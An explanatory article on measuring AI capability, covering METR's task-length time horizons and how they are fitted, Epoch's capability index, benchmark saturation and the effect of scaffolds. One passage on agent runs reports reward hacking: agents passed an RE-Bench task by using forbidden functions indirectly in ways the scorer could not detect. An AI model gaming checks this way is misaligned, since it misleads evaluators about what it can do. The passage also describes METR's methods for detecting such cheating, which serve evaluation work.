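# Units for measuring AI capability: task-length time horizons, model scores and measures of architecture

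## What a unit of AI capability has to do

AI capability means which tasks an artificial intelligence system can complete, how reliably, and at what cost. It has no natural unit comparable to the metre for length. Researchers instead report progress using stand-ins, such as the share of a test's questions that a system gets right, the length of task it can finish, an index that pools many tests, the computation behind the system, or the money it needs to match a person. These numbers measure different things and often seem inconsistent when compared.

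GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR expects GPT-5 to succeed half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person that long. For an 80% success rate, the horizon drops to 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the same model at 150 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. A commenter in the LessWrong thread gave the score at the time on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, as 75%.

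These figures can all be true at once. The two hours are how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 25 minutes come from the same fitted curve, read at a stricter success rate. The 150 comes from Epoch's choice of scale, which puts an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 75% is a share of one fixed collection of problems, and a different collection would give a different share.

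The choice of success rate can also change how much progress the horizons show. Claude Opus 4.5, released about three and a half months after GPT-5, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon had more than doubled since GPT-5, while the 80% horizon had grown by two minutes.

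### Four things a number can describe

Knowing what was measured removes some of the confusion. An architecture is the design of a neural network before training, meaning its kinds of layers and how they connect. Because an untrained design has no test scores, people can only measure its efficiency or its limits, such as how many dependent computing steps it can perform in a row before it must write any output.

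A model is one trained network with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the developer used to train it. This is a property of the model, so it stays the same whatever users later ask.

An agent is a model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs its loop of actions. The scaffold's effect is easiest to see on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives results for one model in two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

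| Astra's reasoning effort | None | Low | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, Standard scaffold | 35.2% | 17.5% | 54.8% | 62.7% |
| Score, Provider Adapter | 96.7% | 98.0% | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Cost in thousands of dollars, Standard scaffold | 49.8 | 38.2 | 40.7 | 26.1 |
| Cost in thousands of dollars, Provider Adapter | 23.5 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 17.3 |

The model is the same in every cell. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra in the Provider Adapter, with its reasoning effort set to none, still beat Astra at full effort in the Standard scaffold by 34 points. TNW also corrected its own earlier comparison of 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two scores came from different scaffolds. In the Standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a gap that is still enormous but smaller than the one that was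 widely circulated.

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which scaffold is fair. ARC Prize uses a generic one so that every company's model faces the same interface. OpenAI replied in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that commercial developers tune the scaffold to each model's features and quirks. Changing two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3%, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (30.2%). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet rejected scaffolds that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize now reports results for both scaffolds with labels, which seems right because the same model with a different scaffold is a different agent.

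The most specific object to measure is an agent with a stated budget. Test-time compute is the computation a model spends while working on a task, after training, and more of it usually raises the score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on all seven hard benchmarks tested, but the gains varied widely. At the budgets typical of published results, scores on advanced mathematics, expert-level exam questions and cybersecurity were well below what more compute could achieve. The shortfall was much smaller on a health benchmark and two software engineering benchmarks. The number of attempts allowed is also part of the budget. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, according to OpenAI figures reported in Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6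 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*.

In a July 2026 note on capability metrics, METR writes a score as a function of expenditure, *s*(*x*). The score alone is fine if the curve flattens early, but it is incomplete without *x* if the curve is still climbing. The *x* should be money, tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) or time rather than a setting like "high effort", because a higher setting doesn't always cost more. In the Standard scaffold, Astra cost about half as much with effort set to maximum as with effort set to none.

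### Why percentages wear out

Buntz (2025) collected mostly developer-reported scores in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*. Opus 4.5 got 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 37.6% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 25.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. A percentage evidently depends as much on the choice of questions as on the model. Using a single test for a decade would make this tolerable, but no test lasts that long.

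Test scores have a floor and a ceiling. A model that scores zero may be one small improvement away from its first correct answer, or nowhere near it. GPT-5.2 scored 100% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, so a better model can only tie with it. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. A chart of the best score then goes flat, even if models keep improving. Saturation can happen quickly. Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, and by September Astra had reached 99.9%, though in the more generous scaffold.

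Percentages also compress differences near 100%. Going from 90% to 99% adds only nine points but removes nine in ten errors. METR's note mentions a transformation that undoes this compression, −log₁₀(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. It counts the "nines" of reliability, so 90% gives 1, 99% gives 2 and 99.9% gives 3. This helps when the last few failures are what matter, but not when a test has no hard questions left.

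Testers can delay saturation by giving agents fewer resources. METR's note cites an evaluation that capped agents at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. Forecasting is a more basic problem. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argues that nobody can predict the test scores of AIs several years off, because nobody has yet written tests hard enough for them. A long-run unit therefore has to carry over from one test to the next. Epoch AI built its index for this purpose, linking 41 benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them.

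### Which claims need which scale

Even a measure that never saturates may not support the claim someone wants to base on it. Statisticians classify scales by how much their values can be relabeled without losing information.

| Scale | Everyday example | What one may change freely | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | Any relabelling that keeps the order | "better" |
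| Interval | Degrees Celsius, calendar years | The zero point and the size of the unit | "twice the jump", "speeding up" |
| Ratio | Length, money, duration | Only the size of the unit | "twice as much", "exponential" |

Whether a quantity grows exponentially can depend on where its scale puts zero. Suppose the temperature on four successive days is 1, 2, 4 and 8 °C, doubling each day. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 33.8, 35.6, 39.2 and 46.4, which do not double, because the two scales have different zeros. The daily rises in Fahrenheit are 1.8, 3.6 and 7.2 degrees, so each rise is still twice the one before, because the ratio between two rises does not depend on the zero.

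A time horizon is a duration, so it is measured on a ratio scale, where four hours is twice two hours. The share of tasks solved is also a ratio scale. The ECI has an arbitrary zero, so saying that one model has double the ECI of another would mean nothing. Epoch claims that its intervals are equal, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

But these scales are in hours, index points and tasks, and most readers want to know about capability. A pupil who spells 40 words on a list correctly has spelled twice as many as a classmate who spells 20, but no teacher would call the first pupil twice as literate. We can use the scores to call one pupil better if more correct words generally go with more ability. We can use a measure to say that one improvement is twice as large as another only if equal steps in the measurement are equal steps in ability, and there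 is a good argument that no present measure of AI meets that condition.

### Logarithmic axes and doubling times

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal differences. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiples, so the step from 4 to 8 minutes is as tall as the step from 6 to 12 hours. A quantity that keeps doubling at a steady pace draws a straight line there, and its slope gives the doubling time, the number of months one doubling takes. If a quantity grows from *H*₁ to *H*₂ in *t* months, then

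doubling time = *t* / log₂(*H*₂ / *H*₁).

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a time horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings in 35 months, one every 4.7 months. On a linear axis with Opus 4.6 at the top, GPT-4 would sit at 1/180 of the height, and the early models would be indistinguishable from zero.

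An estimate based on two models is fragile. The same calculation for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of a little over three months. Serious estimates fit a line through many models, and METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

A logarithmic axis has the advantage that if every horizon is too long by the same factor, the line moves up but its slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human working times. A systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individual people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The slope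 could still be wrong if the error grows with task length, as it might if METR's stronger human testers took the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

### What to ask of a unit

People must therefore be able to compute a unit of AI capability, and it must stay valid as models improve. It should also predict something beyond what it measures, and its readers should be able to understand it.

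Measuring a model's capability in a given unit can take a lot of work. To measure one time horizon, METR runs the agent six times on every task, about a thousand runs in all, and people then check the suspicious runs for cheating. This takes at least one to two weeks, not counting the earlier work of timing human experts. The ECI takes less work because it reuses existing scores, but Epoch requires at least four benchmark results before it rates a model.

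Most units have trouble staying valid as AI models improve. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite behind its published chart, and it needed new, harder tasks to measure the public models of late 2026, which reach up to 27 hours. In its July note, METR says that some units that compare agents with people become undefined or uninformative once an agent matches or beats the human at every level of spending. The ECI has no theoretical maximum, but it can only distinguish between the best models if people keep supplying tests that those models fail.

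Human working time is appealing as a unit mainly because it could be used for prediction. If an agent's horizon were the same on all kinds of task, one could forecast its success on a new job from how long the job takes a person. OpenAI's figures on its own research work allow a rough check. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents there completed 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours by October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. As on METR's tasks, longer assignments are harder and success is rising, but the success rates are lower than the measured horizons would suggest. An agent with a 12-hour horizon, which a public model had already reached in February, ought to complete far more than 46% of three-hour jobs. METR describes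 its tasks as much cleaner than ordinary paid work, which probably explains much of the gap.

A unit of AI capability has to be understandable. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. Two hours is a familiar quantity, whereas Epoch says an ECI score of 150 is meaningless until it is compared with another model's score. But the time horizon is also easier to misread because it is familiar. METR has to explain that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can run unattended for two hours. It also does not mean the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

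## Calculating a task-length time horizon

The idea of measuring AI in units of human time came from forecasting. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when developers would be able to afford the computation to train an AI that transforms the economy. Her answer depended partly on the "effective horizon length" of a task, which is roughly how long a system has to work before its trainers can tell whether it is doing well. Longer horizons required more training computation. Cotra assumed values for the horizon length and did not measure it on existing systems.

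In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo used human time to describe finished systems. An AI is a "*t*-AGI" (artificial general intelligence) if it beats most human experts on most intellectual tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-month AGI would have to beat experts who each had a month of working hours for each task. Nobody has a representative sample of "most tasks", so nobody can calculate *t* for a real system.

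*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the current version of METR's original time-horizon paper, makes Ngo's idea measurable by narrowing it considerably. It covers only software and research tasks, and its AI agents don't compete with experts. They only have to finish a task that took skilled people a known time. METR's hours therefore measure how hard a task is, whereas Ngo's *t* is a time limit for a human competitor.

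### Choosing the tasks

Each task in METR's suite has written instructions, any files needed to start, and a program that scores the result. The original suite had 170 tasks. HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems, supplied most of the 97 tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven eight-hour machine learning research problems. The shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, so METR wrote 66 tasks of 1 to 30 seconds to measure models as old as GPT-2 (2019). It wrote these before seeing any AI attempt them.

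| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data files, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing stock trades about 30 times faster by writing custom graphics-chip code |

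A long task has to be one piece of work. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could solve them at the same time. Finding a few facts in ten million words of text can be divided up in the same way. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. Without this rule, anyone could produce a very long horizon by combining small jobs. Someone building a new suite can check whether a team could finish each task much sooner by dividing it up at the start. If so, the task's length is closer to the length of one part.

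METR also had people complete every task at least once to confirm that the instructions were sufficient. It keeps most of the tasks private so that they don't end up in models' training data.

### Timing people

For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Most people who did the longer tasks were contractors with about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. On the HCAST tasks, they worked in the same computing environment as the agents, with their screens and audio recorded. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. They were skilled but new to the project, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code would often need less time.

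The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Human completion times have a long tail of slow attempts and look roughly like a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so the slowest people have a large effect on the ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted AI success better.

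Failed attempts don't count towards a task's length. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR left out the failures partly because many seemed to have causes that don't apply to an AI. Some people got bored or lacked the right expertise, and the pay scheme encouraged contractors to give up early and move on to a task they could finish. Leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

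METR set the lengths of two groups of tasks differently. On RE-Bench, people had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR set the length at eight hours. The pass mark was the average score of people who had worked seven to nine hours. Another 21 tasks had no usable human timing, so the researchers estimated their lengths.

### Running the agents and checking for cheating

METR first tries a new model on a small development set, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to ability, such as a tool call in the wrong format. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, so that the tuning can't be fitted to the tasks used to calculate the time horizon. Each run has a limit on tokens and time. The original paper used about eight runs per task.

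METR counts each run as a success or a failure. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. For tasks with a graded result, such as how fast a piece of code runs, METR applies a pass mark that represents human performance.

Some successes are false because of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score from the scoring program without doing the task as intended. In one RE-Bench problem, agents must build a language model without certain standard functions, but agents sometimes used those functions indirectly, in ways the scoring program could not detect. METR looks for such cases with language models, keyword searches and manual reading, and human reviewers then correct the scores. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens, since failing because it ran out is weak evidence that a task is too hard.

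### Fitting the curve

For each task there is now a human time and a share of runs in which the agent succeeded. METR fits a logistic curve through these points, separately for each agent:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds at a task, and *t* is the time the task takes a person. The agent's 50% time horizon is *h*, in the same unit as *t*. The slope *β* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1, so *p* is one half for any value of *β*.

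The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal (*h*/*t*)^*β*, so *β* determines how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. Doubling the length of a task halves the odds if *β* = 1 and cuts them by about a third if *β* = 0.6. If *β* were zero, success would not depend on length and the agent would have no horizon. Kwa and colleagues mention the related possibility that a future general AI could have an infinite horizon.

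To find *h* and *β*, the fitting program looks for the values that make the observed results most probable. Apart from a small penalty described below, it maximises the sum over all tasks of

*w* · [*s* ln *p* + (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *p*)],

where *s* is the share of runs that succeeded on a task and *w* is the weight of that task. Any standard logistic regression program can do this with ln *t* as its only input. If the program returns an intercept *a* and a coefficient −*β*, the horizon is *h* = e^(*a*/*β*).

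The paper writes the same curve as *σ*((log *h* − log *t*) · *β*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). This matches the first formula exactly if the logarithms are natural. With base-2 logarithms, the fitted *β* is about 0.69 times as large. The horizon is the same either way, but anyone using a published *β* in the formula needs to know which base the fit used.

METR also adds regularisation, a small penalty that discourages extreme parameter values. In March 2026 METR corrected a regularisation mistake that had affected its measurements, so a horizon quoted before then may differ from the one now on METR's page.

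The method resembles item response theory, a technique from educational testing that places test-takers and questions on one scale. Item response theory normally estimates each question's difficulty from the answers, but METR sets difficulty in advance using human time, so the result is in hours. This works only if human time is a decent guide to how hard a task is for AI. On the original suite it was, at least on average. A regression on the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates.

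The fit also requires some failed attempts. If an agent solved every task in the suite, any horizon well above the longest task would fit the data almost equally well.

### From the 50% horizon to other success rates

Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

*t*ₚ = *h* · (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes. For 80% success, 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is 120 × 0.25 = 30 minutes. If *β* is 0.6, the exponent is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Raising 0.25 to that power gives about 0.099, so the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. The two slopes give these predictions for other task lengths:

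| Human time | Predicted success, *β* = 1 | Predicted success, *β* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 78% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 40% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 30% |

Although the two agents have the same headline horizon, the one with the flatter curve is worse at short tasks and better at long ones. The agent with the steeper curve is the better choice for someone who needs half-hour jobs done reliably.

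METR publishes both the 50% and the 80% horizon, so readers can calculate the slope: *β* = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* between 0.77 and 1. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a factor of four as a rule of thumb in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025).

The same calculation explains why GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost equal 80% horizons although their 50% horizons differ by a factor of two. GPT-5's horizons, 137 and 25 minutes, give a *β* of about 0.81, and Opus 4.5's, 289 and 27 minutes, give 0.58. On a four-hour task the curves predict 39% success for GPT-5 and 53% for Opus 4.5, but on a task of just under half an hour they predict about 80% for both. Taken at face value, the newer model, Opus 4.5, is better at long tasks but hardly better at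 short ones. METR's error bars are wide, so some of the difference in slope could be due to chance.

The formula also gives a 99% horizon, but that figure is unreliable. For the 120-minute agent, it is 73 seconds if *β* is 1 and about 3 seconds if *β* is 0.6. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure. Measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would spoil the result.

### Weights and error bars

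Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as the HCAST family in which the agent has to make crosswords of different sizes. An agent that is good at one is probably good at the others, so ten crossword tasks provide less information than ten unrelated tasks. METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of nine, each task gets a weight of 1/3 and the family gets a total of 3. This is a compromise between counting every task equally, which would give the family 9, and counting every family equally, which would give it 1.

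The error bars come from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Kwa and colleagues create 10,000 artificial versions of the results. For each version, they draw task families at random with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. They then draw tasks within each chosen family and runs within each chosen task. They repeat the whole fit on each version, and the middle 95% of the 10,000 estimates is the confidence interval. Drawing whole families first keeps related tasks together. Treating every run as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

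The intervals are wide, especially above the estimate. On the original suite, Opus 4.5's horizon of 289 minutes had an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes, or about two to 21 hours. The later Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee's article. The upper end depends on how an agent does on the few longest tasks, and in some of the artificial versions the agent fails hardly any tasks. The intervals reflect chance in which tasks and runs were sampled, but not error in the human times.

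Two models' horizons can be compared more precisely than their separate confidence intervals suggest, because METR ran both models on the same tasks. If the suite contains many tasks that are easy for AI relative to their length, for example, both horizons will be too long. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon.

### What the hours mean

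The hours in a time horizon are human working hours, so a horizon of 27 hours means a little over three eight-hour working days. Kwa and colleagues likewise count a month as about 167 hours. Converting a horizon into weeks or months using calendar time gives a figure more than four times too small.

The calculation does not use the agent's running time, which METR does not report exactly because it varies greatly with the company serving the model and the setup. Agents are usually faster than people, partly because they write a program in one go and have less to look up. A claim that an agent worked on its own for 30 hours is therefore not evidence of a 30-hour horizon. The agent might have spent those hours on something a person would finish in an afternoon, or on work that would take a person months.

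### The original results

Kwa and colleagues estimated the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of models' horizons against release date, using models that were at the frontier when released. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. The fitted line gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were much shorter but doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 days.

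o3 was above the line by more than chance would easily explain, which suggested that progress had become faster from 2024. With only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, the authors had low confidence in a trend fitted to those years alone.

### Version 1.1

By early 2026 the original suite had too few hard tasks, with only 14 of the 170 taking people eight hours or more. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST and dropped 15 for its next version, Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228. It also revised 53 others, in many cases because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring programs had errors or agents could cheat on them. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

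| | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Horizon of the first GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time, models since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
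| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

GPT-5's estimated time horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes on the original task suite and 3 hours 34 minutes on version 1.1, an increase of 55% with no change to the model. Comparing a newer model's horizon on version 1.1 with GPT-5's original figure would therefore overstate the progress between them. Every new estimate should be reported with the version of the suite used.

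The recent trend also became steeper, because the estimates for old models went down while those for new models went up. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 did not change, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and carried over their old horizons. The start date affects the doubling time even more than the task suite does. Within version 1.1, the doubling time is 196 days if the trend line starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024.

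METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The change had little effect. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect.

Doubling the number of long tasks reduced the uncertainty in the longest horizon estimates. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 went from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But METR relied on estimates of how long humans take for 26 of the 31 long tasks, so the longest horizons depended on the task lengths it had checked least.

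Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and Cotra, who had by then joined METR, described its results in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Of 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. METR concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it had to build longer tasks, because most of those used in the original calculation had taken contractors eight hours or less.

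### The harder tasks of November 2026

METR added the new tasks in its November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR estimates that some of them would take people far longer than the original ones, and others are more open-ended. The horizons of up to 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues report come from the new tasks with checkable answers.

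Their doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days, is about half the original seven months. It is closer to version 1.1's estimates, falling between the doubling times since 2023 and since 2024. Newsroom America gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, which is wrong for the March 2025 paper but close to version 1.1's figure for models since 2023.

If the original trend of doubling every seven months had continued from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, the best models would have reached roughly 12 hours by November 2026. The measured 27 hours is more than twice that. Part of the gap could come from the tasks, because the 110-minute and 27-hour figures come from different suites, and the change to version 1.1 moved one model's time horizon by 55%. A change that large would raise the projection to about 19 hours, still well short of 27.

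The open-ended tasks are harder to convert into hours because the calculation requires a clear success or failure for every run. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the results. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The 27-hour figure applies to work that a program can check. The update also includes an index fitted across tests, which expresses capability without converting it into human time.

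## Checking a time horizon before relying on it

The error bars on a time horizon don't account for errors in the human times, the choice of curve, or any exposure the model had to the tasks during training. Most of what is known about the size of these errors comes from version 1.1 of the task suite and one model, Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026, METR recalculated the model's published 50% horizon of 12 hours in more than a dozen ways. Opus 4.6 was then the model closest to the limit of the suite, so its result depended most on the assumptions used to calculate it.

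### Too few long tasks

METR considers task selection the largest source of error, often a factor of two in either direction. The 228 tasks in version 1.1 span lengths from one second to about 30 hours, so any one part of that range contains few of them.

During 2025 the best models' horizons moved through the range from one to four hours, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It failed all six of the suite's two-to-four-hour tasks, most of which were hacking contests, and those failures pulled the whole curve down.

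A time horizon estimate also becomes unreliable when a model solves nearly every task, because too few failures remain to put an upper limit on it. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours (apparently the figure before a correction in March 2026) to eight or 20. The model's confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours is lopsided for the same reason.

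METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours dates from May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Two models that both score above 16 hours can't be ranked by their horizons.

The harder tasks of November 2026 raise the limit, but long tasks are expensive to time. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. According to a comment in the forum thread *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the human times for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years to collect and are still incomplete.

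### The choice of curve

METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail at trivial ones. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the formula gives a 1 in 720 chance of failing a one-minute task if the slope *β* is 1, and about 1 in 50 if *β* is 0.6. A handful of such failures would be very unlikely under the steeper curve, so fitting the data produces a flatter one.

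When a model's horizon is near the top of the suite's range, failures on very easy tasks lower its 80% horizon and raise its 50% horizon. These failures flatten the fitted curve, which pivots at a length where the model succeeds somewhat more than half the time, because most tasks are shorter than its horizon. The flatter curve predicts less success on tasks below that length, so it crosses 80% at a shorter length, and more success on tasks above it, so it crosses 50% at a longer length. The suite has no tasks above 30 hours, so there is little data on long tasks to correct this.

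METR tested how failures on short tasks affect time horizons by counting every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success. This could only raise the model's success rate, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. An agent that made more mistakes on trivial tasks could therefore have a longer 50% horizon.

The regularisation mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had a similar effect. The penalty on steep slopes flattened every curve slightly. This lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models, shortened those of weak ones and generally lowered the 80% horizons. When METR made the penalty negligible, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

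METR also tried 11 other ways of relating success to task length. One multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even a trivial task carried a small risk of failure. Others used curves that approach 100% more slowly, or a rolling average with no assumed shape. For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for most other models varied less.

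METR tested each method by fitting it with a family of tasks left out and then predicting the results on that family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best. This undermines the earlier comparison between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose separately fitted slopes were 0.81 and 0.58. Much of that difference is probably noise, as is much of the evidence that Opus 4.5 hardly improved on short tasks.

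Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, also warned in a January 2026 note for METR that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, its 80% horizon can fall.

Statisticians disagree about whether METR's published 80% horizons are too high or too low. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* refits the data with a Bayesian model and estimates that they are about ten times too high. A different Bayesian model, by a statistician who does some work with METR, gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as the published ones.

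The logistic curve does not build the exponential trend into the results, as some critics suspect, because the fit doesn't use release dates and almost any falling curve puts the midpoint between success and failure in about the same place. A stronger objection is that one can recover roughly the same trend from the list of task lengths and each model's overall score, without knowing which tasks the model solved. The horizon therefore contains little information beyond the score and mainly expresses that score in hours.

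In fitting its curve, METR also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, the best models' time horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, mostly within the flat range. If Fithian's curve is right, some of that growth took little improvement in capability, and the doublings since then represent more.

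### Noise in the human times

METR compared different people's successful attempts at the same task and found that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length. If the errors are independent, averaging three attempts reduces that factor to about 1.8. But most of the longest tasks have only a researcher's estimate of their length, and 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four.

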